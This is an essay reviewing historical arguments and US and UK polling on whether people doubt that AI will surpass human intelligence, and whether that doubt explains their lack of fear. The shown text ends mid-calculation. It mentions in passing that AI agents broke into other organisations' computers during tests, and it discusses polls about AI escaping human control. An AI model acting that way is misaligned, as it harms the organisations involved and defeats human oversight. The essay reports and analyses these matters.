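# Why many people doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence, and whether that doubt explains a lack of fear

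## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that people will eventually build such a system, and that it could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. This possibility is called existential risk from AI. Surveys and forecasts often use a lower threshold, human-level AI, which means AI that does almost all intellectual or economically relevant tasks at least as well as a typical human, though the wording varies by survey.

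Many people hear the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous and stay calm. Some writers who find the argument convincing suggest that these people are calm because they don't expect superintelligence to arrive, not because they have judged it safe. If so, their lack of fear rests mostly on a forecast about technology, and evidence about the technology should change it. Otherwise, they could come to expect superintelligence and remain about as calm as before.

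*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, makes the claim most plainly, arguing that most people are less scared of building superintelligence than Eliezer Yudkowsky is because "they don't really believe that anyone can or will actually do it". According to the review, they have no settled conviction that building it would go fine. The book under review is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would mean human extinction. The reviewer agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

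"Can or will" covers two doubts. Some people may think superintelligence is impossible, while others may think it is possible but expect the companies to fail or stop. Doubt about timing often accompanies these, but it is a weaker reason for calm than it seems. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, put human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to. So did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set out the case for concern that year. Both still considered the danger worth working on immediately.

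### Earlier versions

Older texts contain related ideas, but none of the four best known puts the matter quite as the 2025 reviewer did.

Nine years after Alan Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966), which many later writers date to 1965. The paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the text in May 1964, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In the paper, he observed that highly intelligent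 people can overlook the intelligence explosion. His example was the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Bowden's remark does not consider what such a machine might build next.

This comes close to the modern claim, since it concerns a failure to imagine machines surpassing human intelligence. But Good's paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. On that view, Bowden was missing an opportunity at least as much as a danger, so Good was not mainly complaining that people were too relaxed.

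In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008, drafted by August 2006), Yudkowsky wrote that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris, or by a child's cancer diagnosis, will "discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm". His explanation is that people react to descriptions of events, and the phrase "end of the world", which they associate with novels, myth and prophecy, puts them into a different mode of thinking. This explanation doesn't depend on doubt about AI and would apply equally to an asteroid or an engineered virus. He called the observation anecdotal and noted that no experiments on the psychology of existential risk yet existed.

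Yudkowsky ends the same chapter by advising critics to find an opponent's factual mistakes before looking for psychological ones, because any true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will seem to match at least one known psychological error. Showing that sceptics lack imagination, for example, would not show that superintelligence is coming.

Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit that June, shifted the emphasis from belief to feeling. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, told his audience that most of them would find his account of AI destroying humanity "kind of cool", whereas nobody would enjoy a talk forecasting famine for their grandchildren. He then included himself: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk." Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, attributed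 the missing response to "most people", which leaves out his admission about himself. Harris thought the arrival of superhuman AI was close to inevitable and disaster was likely, and still felt no fear. He is a counterexample to the claim that calm comes from disbelief, or at least that it comes only from disbelief.

Harris treated doubters separately. He argued that anyone who thinks superintelligence will never come must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their machines, or that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Researchers most often reassured him that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. He called that a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it would take to make the technology safe.

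Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the word "denial" about experts in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which draws on a chapter of the book, collects the arguments that AI researchers and prominent commentators gave for not worrying. Some express disbelief that AI will surpass human intelligence. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, described superhuman robots as probably not even possible. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. Andrew Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

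Others in Russell's collection accept, at least for the sake of discussion, that AI will surpass human intelligence, and predict that this would go well. Researchers told him they could always switch the machine off. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies, and Yann LeCun, then directing AI research at Facebook, expected machines to have no destructive drives unless engineers put them there. Russell's evidence therefore includes two different grounds for calm, doubt that such AI will arrive and confidence that it would be safe. He suspected that tribalism lay behind the AI100 statement, with researchers defending their field against what felt like an attack, but he presented this as a guess.

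The 2025 reviewer is the only one of these writers who makes a claim about what most people believe and why they are calm. Checking that claim requires surveys and experiments.

### Three routes to calm

A person might be calm about superintelligence because they don't believe it will arrive. After several employees of the AI company Anthropic announced online that AI could kill billions of people within a few years, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to create superintelligent AI, because nobody knows how to. Others have the same doubt without any view on the technology. *If the superintelligence were near fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes people who infer from how AI companies behave that superintelligence cannot be close. The essay considers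 this a bad rule of thumb, but it is an understandable one for somebody who cannot judge the research.

Being confident that superintelligence would go well is different from doubting that it will arrive. Someone who shares LeCun's view of machine motives can expect it within ten years and look forward to it. News of faster progress will not frighten this person and may well please them.

People can be inattentive, or feel that the whole thing is remote, without having an opinion about either question. In *Human Compatible* Russell imagined an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, nobody doubts the aliens, but humanity's reply is an automatic out-of-office message. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, similarly says that after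 the open letters and the warnings from famous researchers, people "moved on" and began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties.

Other people's calm can contribute to this. Yudkowsky described an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke entered a room from under a door. Of the subjects who were alone, 75% reported it. When two people working with the experimenters sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10% of subjects did. Everyone could see the smoke, but people in a group look to one another to judge whether there is an emergency, while each tries to appear calm.

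A little arithmetic shows why the route matters. If harm can come only from superintelligence, then

total risk = probability of arrival × probability of harm, given arrival.

A doubter might put the chance that AI surpasses human intelligence at 10% and the chance of harm if it does at 50%, for a total risk of 5%. An optimist who puts those chances at 90% and about 5.6% also ends up at 5%. If new evidence persuaded both of them that AI was 99% likely to surpass us, the doubter's total would jump to almost 50%, while the optimist's would rise only to about 5.5%. Moving the optimist would take an argument about control and machine motives. If that argument raised the optimist's chance of harm to 50%, with the first chance still at 90%, the total would be 45%. A third person might already accept 90% and 50%, and so a total risk of 45%, but feel no particular fear. Neither argument would change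 that, because this person already agrees with both.

The formula leaves out harm from AI that never becomes superintelligent. Newport's title allows for such harm, and *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of *Human Compatible* in Physics Today, complains that too many people write about superintelligence when problems such as algorithmic injustice are more pressing. If "harm" includes serious damage short of extinction, and the doubter gives it a 20% chance in a world without superintelligence, that adds 0.90 × 0.20, or 18 percentage points, for a total of 23%. So a person can disbelieve in superintelligence and still be quite worried about AI.

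A 5% chance is also not obviously low enough to leave anyone calm. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. The probability a person states is separate from the fear they feel, so a survey has to measure both.

### How polls measure belief and fear

A poll that asks only how worried people are cannot distinguish the three routes. To test the claim, a poll must ask the same people whether they expect AI to surpass human intelligence and whether they fear AI. Preferably, it would also ask what they think would happen if AI did surpass us. Each answer depends on how the pollster asks the question.

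The largest differences come from whether the question names the danger. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, distinguished a question that let people name the main risks of AI in their own words from separate questions in which Pew supplied the topic. People tend to report much more worry when a poll names the danger than they would raise themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and have an interest in explaining why it has not mobilised, but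 the two results are compatible, because someone can be sincerely concerned when asked and not think about the subject again for months. Even the ranking probably overstates how often people think of AI, since it also names the topic for them.

The level of concern also depends on whose future the question is about. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies online, asked people to rate their concern about AI's effects on society and on themselves from 0 to 5. Average concern was about half a point higher for society, although 54% of respondents gave the same rating for both.

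Acquiescence is the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In the American poll behind Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 60% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Since these add up to 113%, at least 13% of respondents must have called both likely. They could consistently believe both, since AI could help cure cancer and later destroy humanity, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same overlap. Pollsters can check for this habit by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 53% of one half agree that AI will destroy humanity and 65% of the other half agree that it will not, some of the agreement is habit.

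Survey respondents who agree with every statement are a particular problem for the claim that disbelief explains a lack of fear. They will agree both that AI will surpass humans and that AI frightens them, so belief and fear will appear to go together even if neither influences the other.

Answers that people make up on the spot usually have the opposite effect, hiding a link between belief and fear where one exists. Most respondents who have never considered superintelligence will still choose an answer, and might choose a different one a week later. Specialists can do this too. Yudkowsky recalled once giving a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and later wondering where he had got the numbers. He also cited an experiment in which people answered factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer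 fell outside 42.6% of the ranges. Poll answers will therefore be noisier than the 10% and 50% of the doubter above. Offering a "don't know" option helps, as does asking the same people the same question twice, some weeks apart, and counting how many change their answer.

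## How many people think AI will surpass human intelligence?

The share of people who hold "arrival belief", the belief that AI will become more intelligent than humans, whatever they think would follow, depends heavily on how the pollster asks. When YouGov, which polls members of its own online panel, asks Americans directly whether AI will become more intelligent than people, about six in ten say that it will or that it already is. In another YouGov poll seven months later, about six in ten said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence.

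### The direct question

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,132 US adult citizens from 5 to 7 March how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". Of these, 13% said it already is, 25% thought it very likely, 22% somewhat likely, 15% not very likely and 9% not likely at all. The other 17% were not sure.

These answers seem to conflict with what the reviewer in The Argument wrote, that most people don't really believe anyone can or will build superintelligence. Only 24% of respondents doubted that AI would overtake people, or 41% including everyone who was unsure. But the question sets a lower bar than the reviewer does, because an AI could be somewhat more intelligent than people without being a superintelligence. "Eventually" also has no deadline, so someone thinking of 2030 and someone thinking of 2300 would give the same answer.

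The result was almost the same a year earlier. In March 2024 YouGov put the question to 1,073 US adult citizens, and 14% said AI was already more intelligent than people while 44% thought it likely to become so. The total rose from 58% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, well within each poll's margin of error of about four points. YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), a one-question poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023, probably found slightly more belief. Its two most popular answers drew 30% and 27%. If those were the two "likely" options, which fits the later results best, 57% thought it likely, not counting anyone who said it had already happened. The share of people who think AI has surpassed or will surpass human intelligence does not seem to have grown between 2023 and 2025, though chatbots improved a great deal.

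The share of people who expect AI to surpass human intelligence may have grown since. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens from 18 February to 1 March 2026 and asked whether *any* technology would become more intelligent than people. 19% said one already had and 46% thought it likely, for a total of 65%. The wording is broader, though, so respondents could have had a search engine or a chess computer in mind. The share who thought it unlikely was 23%, almost the same as the year before. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 74% said it had happened or was likely to, so familiarity with the industry does not seem to make people more doubtful.

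Nor does doubt vary much with age. In the March 2025 poll the age groups answered as follows:

| Age | Already is | Very or somewhat likely | Not likely | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 8% | 52% | 26% | 14% |
| 30–44 | 13% | 52% | 22% | 12% |
| 45–64 | 15% | 43% | 22% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 14% | 42% | 22% | 21% |

Each group contained between 204 and 378 people, so a gap of about five points could easily be due to chance. The clearest pattern is that people over 45 were less willing to say AI was likely to surpass human intelligence and more often unsure. Women differed from men in a similar way, with 21% of women and 12% of men unsure, but nearly equal shares (24% and 22%) thought it unlikely. Democrats were slightly more doubtful than Republicans (26% to 22%). Doubters were well short of a majority in every group.

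### Two majorities that don't fit together

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, and it was this poll that Android Central reported under a headline about AI destroying humanity. Respondents rated how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". Leaving aside the destruction of humanity, they answered:

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
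|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 27% | 10% |

So 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control. Many people must have said both. Only 39% rated "never surpass" as unlikely. Even if every one of them was also among the 63% who expected a loss of control, the other 24% must have come from people who thought AI would never surpass us:

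61 + 63 − 100 = 24.

That is the minimum overlap. It would be about 38% (0.61 × 0.63) if the two answers were independent, and it could be as high as 61%.

The calculation works only if the same people answered both items, and they appear to have. YouGov labels the questions in this poll that went only to chatbot users or to a random half of the sample, and this question has no such label. It also had no "not sure" option, so every row adds up to 100%. A few people may have skipped an item, but skipping is rare in these polls. In March 2025, even the AI question with the most missing answers was answered by 1,117 of the 1,132 respondents.

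A person can hold both views without contradicting themselves, since a computer worm has little or no intelligence and can still be very hard to stop. But the statement respondents saw described an AI "so intellectually advanced" that humans would lose control, which makes the two views harder to reconcile. Such an AI could still be less intelligent than people overall, perhaps because it escaped control by being exceptionally good at hacking, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of Americans had thought of this.

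A simpler explanation is that "somewhat likely" means different things to different people. Suppose someone thinks AI could escape control only by surpassing human intelligence. The chance that AI never surpasses us and the chance that it escapes control can then add up to at most 100%. Someone who gives each a 40% chance is consistent, while someone who gives each a 70% chance is not, but both might answer "somewhat likely" to both questions, so their poll answers wouldn't reveal the difference. Most respondents did choose one of the two middle answers rather than a more emphatic one, with 67% doing so on "never surpass" and 65% on loss of control. The 22% who answered "very likely" to the first question and the 25% who did so to the second could be entirely different people.

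### Why doubt rose from 24% to 61%

The October result is also hard to reconcile with the one from March, when only 24% thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people. Opinion could have shifted, but a 37-point jump in seven months would be extraordinary after a year in which belief had moved by two points.

The lack of a "not sure" option in October explains some of the gap. If all 17% who were unsure in March had been forced to choose and had chosen doubt, the total would have reached 41%, still 20 points below October's. The October statement also contained two claims, that AI will continue to improve and that it will never surpass human intelligence. Almost everyone can agree with the first, and some respondents may have paid more attention to it than to the second.

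Acquiescence probably accounts for much of the rest. The two questions run in opposite directions, so a respondent inclined to call things likely would look like a believer in March and a doubter in October. A simple model shows how large this group might be. Let *a* be the share of people who would call either statement likely, and let *d* be the share of doubters among everyone else. After removing those who were unsure, 71% of the March sample said AI would surpass people or already had. Then

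*a* + (1 − *a*)*d* = 0.61 in October, and

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) = 0.71 in March.

Adding the two equations gives 1 + *a* = 1.32, so *a* is 32% and *d* is about 43%. On these assumptions, 29% of Americans firmly doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence, 39% firmly expect it, and 32% would agree with either statement. These estimates are rough, because they come from two different samples and the model explains the whole discrepancy by a habit of agreeing, when the double-barrelled wording must also have played a part. But they suggest that a large share of the public has no settled view, and that each poll's majority includes some people who would not defend their answer.

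### Making people choose one statement

Since 7 January 2021, YouGov's twice-yearly US tracker, *Robot intelligence*, has asked people to pick the one statement they most agree with, which prevents them from agreeing with two opposing ones. The choices are that most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to do so in the future, or that they never will. People can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) lists eleven waves up to 31 December 2025, each with between 1,001 and 1,085 US adults. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes the tracker as one of the few sources for following such opinions over time, because most surveys of attitudes to AI offer only a snapshot. With samples of this size, though, a change of three or four points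 between one wave and the next may be only sampling error.

YouGov also runs a British tracker, *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, with about 2,000 adults in each wave. In an older YouGov poll of Britons on the same subject, 21% thought robots were already more intelligent than humans, 38% thought they would be in time and 20% thought they never would be. Together, the first two groups make up 59%, very close to the 60% of Americans who gave the equivalent answers about AI in March 2025. The share answering "never" was 20% in the British poll, where it was one of several options, and 61% in the October poll, where respondents rated it on its own.

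The comparison is loose because the poll is several years old and from a different country, Britain, but it suggests that the March figure is the better guide. When people can also choose the opposite view, most do not choose "never".

Age mattered more in the British results than in the American ones. Among young people in the British poll, 26% thought robots had already overtaken humans, 48% thought they would be able to, and 12% said "never". Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 18%, 35% and 26%. The 2025 American poll has no such gap, and its youngest group was, if anything, the most doubtful. The word "robot" could be one reason for the difference, or chatbots may have changed how older people think about machines since the British poll, but the available figures aren't enough to tell which.

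People disagree about what counts as a robot. When YouGov gave Britons a list of technologies, 61% counted automated machines such as driverless cars and robotic vacuum cleaners as robots. Half counted Alexa or Siri, and 22% counted self-checkout machines and cash machines. Probably few people think that *most* robots, including the vacuum cleaners, are more intelligent than humans, although that is the literal meaning of the first option in the American tracker. People who choose it are more likely expressing a general impression that machines have become very clever.

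### What people mean by more intelligent

The share of people who say AI is already ahead depends on whom they compare it with. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens from 16 to 20 July 2026, 33% said AI can currently think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. So 58% thought AI could think at least as well as the average person. This does not mean they believed human-level AI had arrived, since YouGov asked only about thinking in general.

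Answers varied by the kind of question. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% worse. YouGov's *AI* (2026), based on a poll that ended on 2 April, also reports doubts about AI's creativity, with 38% trusting AI at least a fair amount to create original ideas and 52% trusting it little or not at all. In July, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never did to rate it above humans on all three kinds of question. Using AI may impress people, or people who are already impressed may use it more.

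Respondents did not seem to have a consistent scale of intelligence in mind. More people rated AI above a high school student than below one, by a margin of 27 points. The margin was 4 points for the average person, 2 for the average computer programmer and 1 for the average college professor. Taken literally, these answers imply a wide gap in thinking ability between a high school student and an average adult, and almost none between an average adult and a professor. AI also beat Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, although most American adults lean towards one of those parties and AI beat the average person by only 4. Partisanship explains this, because people rated the other party's supporters harshly. Many also placed AI above politicians, with 52% saying it thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% saying so of Joe Biden. Some of these answers reflect opinions of Trump or Biden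 more than opinions of AI.

The 13% who said in March 2025 that AI was already more intelligent than people can't have meant superintelligence in the sense that worries Yudkowsky, since no such system existed. Some of them may have been thinking of how much a chatbot knows. To them, "AI more intelligent than people" would describe something already on their phones, so they would have little reason to find it alarming. Counting them as expecting superintelligence would overstate how many people do.

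Gallup (2026) describes a similar view of present AI: Americans increasingly see it as comparable to people, but not as better.

### When people expect it

Questions about dates are more relevant to the reviewer's claim, because someone who expects smarter-than-human AI only centuries from now could reasonably ignore it for now. For *What does the public think about AI?*, a report by the polling company Public First, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked Americans when someone would first develop an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", that was as smart as a human. 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. Those figures include 28% who thought it had already happened.

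That 28% is twice the 14% who told YouGov two months earlier that AI was already more intelligent than people. The difference makes sense, since matching humans is easier than surpassing them. Only about 27% of Americans expected human-level AI to arrive between 2024 and the end of the 2030s, so the majority depends on including the 28% who thought it had already arrived.

Over 40% of respondents also said that no AI could match human intelligence unless it could feel emotions. AI researchers usually define human-level AI by the tasks it can do, so a system could meet their definition without feelings. Someone who insists on emotions might therefore say that AI will never match humans, yet still expect it to outperform them at science, business and war. That person would appear in a poll as a doubter despite expecting the kind of AI that writers on AI risk warn about.

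Dupont and colleagues also asked about an AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human. The meaning of "ten times as intelligent" is unclear, but the question comes closer to superintelligence than any of YouGov's. Fewer people thought this had already happened, and somewhat more thought it never would, but about half still expected it by the end of the 2040s. If those answers are sincere, many people in the United States in 2024 did not believe something like superintelligence would arrive, but they were not a clear majority.

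In the same survey, 44% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build a superintelligence, so they could not already have decided that the attempt would fail.

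## How afraid of AI are people?

The claim that people are calm because they doubt superintelligence will arrive can be true only if they are calm. The reviewer in The Argument said only that most people are less scared than Yudkowsky, but people could be less scared than he is and still be afraid. Whether they count as unafraid depends on how pollsters measure fear. Most Americans say they are concerned about AI when a pollster names a danger. Far fewer put AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction or describe themselves as scared, and very few voters treated it as a priority in the spring of 2026.

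### Answers to a direct question

In March 2025, 37% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", while 49% were not concerned and 15% were not sure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% not concerned. The share who were "very concerned" was 14% in the first poll and 38% in the second. The two questions are too different for these results to show how concern changed over the 18 months between the polls.

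Other polls have used different wordings. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) summarised a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, with a scale that ran up to near certainty that AI will destroy humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which people rated several possible consequences of AI, including extinction. The table compares these polls with the YouGov question, which YouGov (2023) also asked in April 2023, and with the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025.

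| Date | Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| July 2023 | Axios | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | AI is likely to destroy humanity at some point | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
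| September 2026 | Blaze Media | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

The two highest figures are more than three years apart, and both come from questions about whether AI *could* threaten humanity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can honestly say it could happen and that this concerns them, but would not call it likely. Results also differ between polls that used the word "likely", with 53% choosing it in one and 27% in another. Part of the reason may be that the Yahoo/YouGov poll had no "not sure" option, and all five of its predictions got a majority of "likely" answers.

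The 2023 results show how much wording can matter. YouGov ran both polls less than four months apart, and their figures differed by 29 points, equal to most of the 36-point difference between March 2025 and September 2026. The comparison isn't perfect, because the think tank polled voters and asked what they believed, not how concerned they were. The "not sure" option accounts for much less of the 36-point difference, since leaving out everyone who chose it in March 2025 would raise YouGov's figure only from 37% to 43%.

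Polls that repeated the same YouGov question show that the share of people concerned that AI would end the human race fell between April 2023 and March 2025. It fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) polled 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024, and the share was hardly different the following March.

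In February and March 2026, 41% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Some may have had technologies other than AI in mind, so the share concerned about AI alone was probably no higher. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, about the same as everyone else.

### After the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Current and former employees of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing down. According to Blaze Media, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him that companies should pace development. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

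Politico's poll began on 13 September, while this was in the news. It found that 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity: 17% thought it would almost certainly happen, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded the total up to two-thirds, but the people who chose "moderate" may include many who don't worry much about it.

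CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. When respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The more common fear, that people will use AI to do harm, doesn't require AI to surpass human intelligence.

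An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Neither answer directly measures fear. People can think it very important for the government to keep drinking water clean, for example, without being afraid to drink it.

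The Quinnipiac University Poll can help show whether the summer frightened people, because it asked both before and after whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). By September the figure was 53%, so on this question the whole increase came before the summer.

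Other polls also found widespread worry before July. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in the last full week of June and found that about half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited about AI.

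However, the question about day-to-day life could easily miss a growing fear of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If the figure for moderates was between those of the two groups, the national figure in September was between 44% and 61%, above the 37% of March 2025. Concern about extinction has therefore probably risen, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the summer from that of anything else in the previous three years.

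This political gap seems to be recent. In July 2023, about three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may partly explain the gap, but conservatives are no less concerned than in 2023, so at most he kept their concern from rising as liberals' concern did.

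The age gap has also reversed. In March 2025, 54% of Americans aged 65 and over told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the October 2026 poll that The Pulse of NH reported, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The overall levels are hard to compare because YouGov offered a neutral answer and the later poll apparently did not, but that difference alone is unlikely to have reversed the order of the age groups.

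### Where AI ranks among other dangers

Asking people to choose between several dangers reduces the effect of naming only one in the question. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI were picked by 16%, one percentage point more than a volcano or tsunami. Five months earlier, more than twice that share had said they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

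Part of the difference comes from the limit of three choices, since a person could consider AI a serious threat and still place it fourth. The limit may also explain why Democrats picked AI less often than Republicans (12% to 18%), since 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. But AI also ranked low when people judged each danger separately. In 2023, 44% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which put it seventh of nine threats, ahead of a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. Nuclear weapons led with 70%.

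A list still reminds people that AI is a possible answer. In an online survey of 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024, researchers instead asked what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years and left three blank spaces for answers. About 9% mentioned AI. The question itself brought up extinction, so the share who think about AI and extinction unprompted must be smaller.

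Asking people about AI instead of extinction gives a similar picture. During the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, when the British press was full of warnings about human survival, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons think first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI comes up, while 50% think first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. The results were almost the same as in an earlier poll, so the week's headlines had not changed what came to mind first.

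Americans do fear AI in other ways, sometimes more than older dangers. In the spring of 2026, AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's survey of American fears for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both ranked above climate change. Present-day AI is enough to cause these fears about elections and incomes.

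Extinction also ranks last among the possible harms of AI. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 37% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while concern about 15 other harms ranged from 64% for the reinforcement of social biases to 85% for misleading video and audio. The events of 2026 do not seem to have changed this order. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 54% of it increasing economic inequality, compared with 33% for extinction.

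### Concerned but not scared

YouGov also asks people to tick every word on a list that describes how they feel about advances in AI. The share who ticked "scared" was 22% in both 2024 and March 2025, and 23% in the poll completed on 2 April 2026. In both later polls, the most common choices were "cautious", at 54%, and "concerned", at 47%. About as many people were hopeful as scared. Only 11% or 12% called themselves indifferent, so most of those who were not scared had some other feeling about AI.

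The March 2025 poll asked the same people about extinction and about their feelings, so the answers can be compared. Even if everyone who ticked "scared" was also among the 37% who were concerned that AI would end the human race, then

37 − 22 = 15

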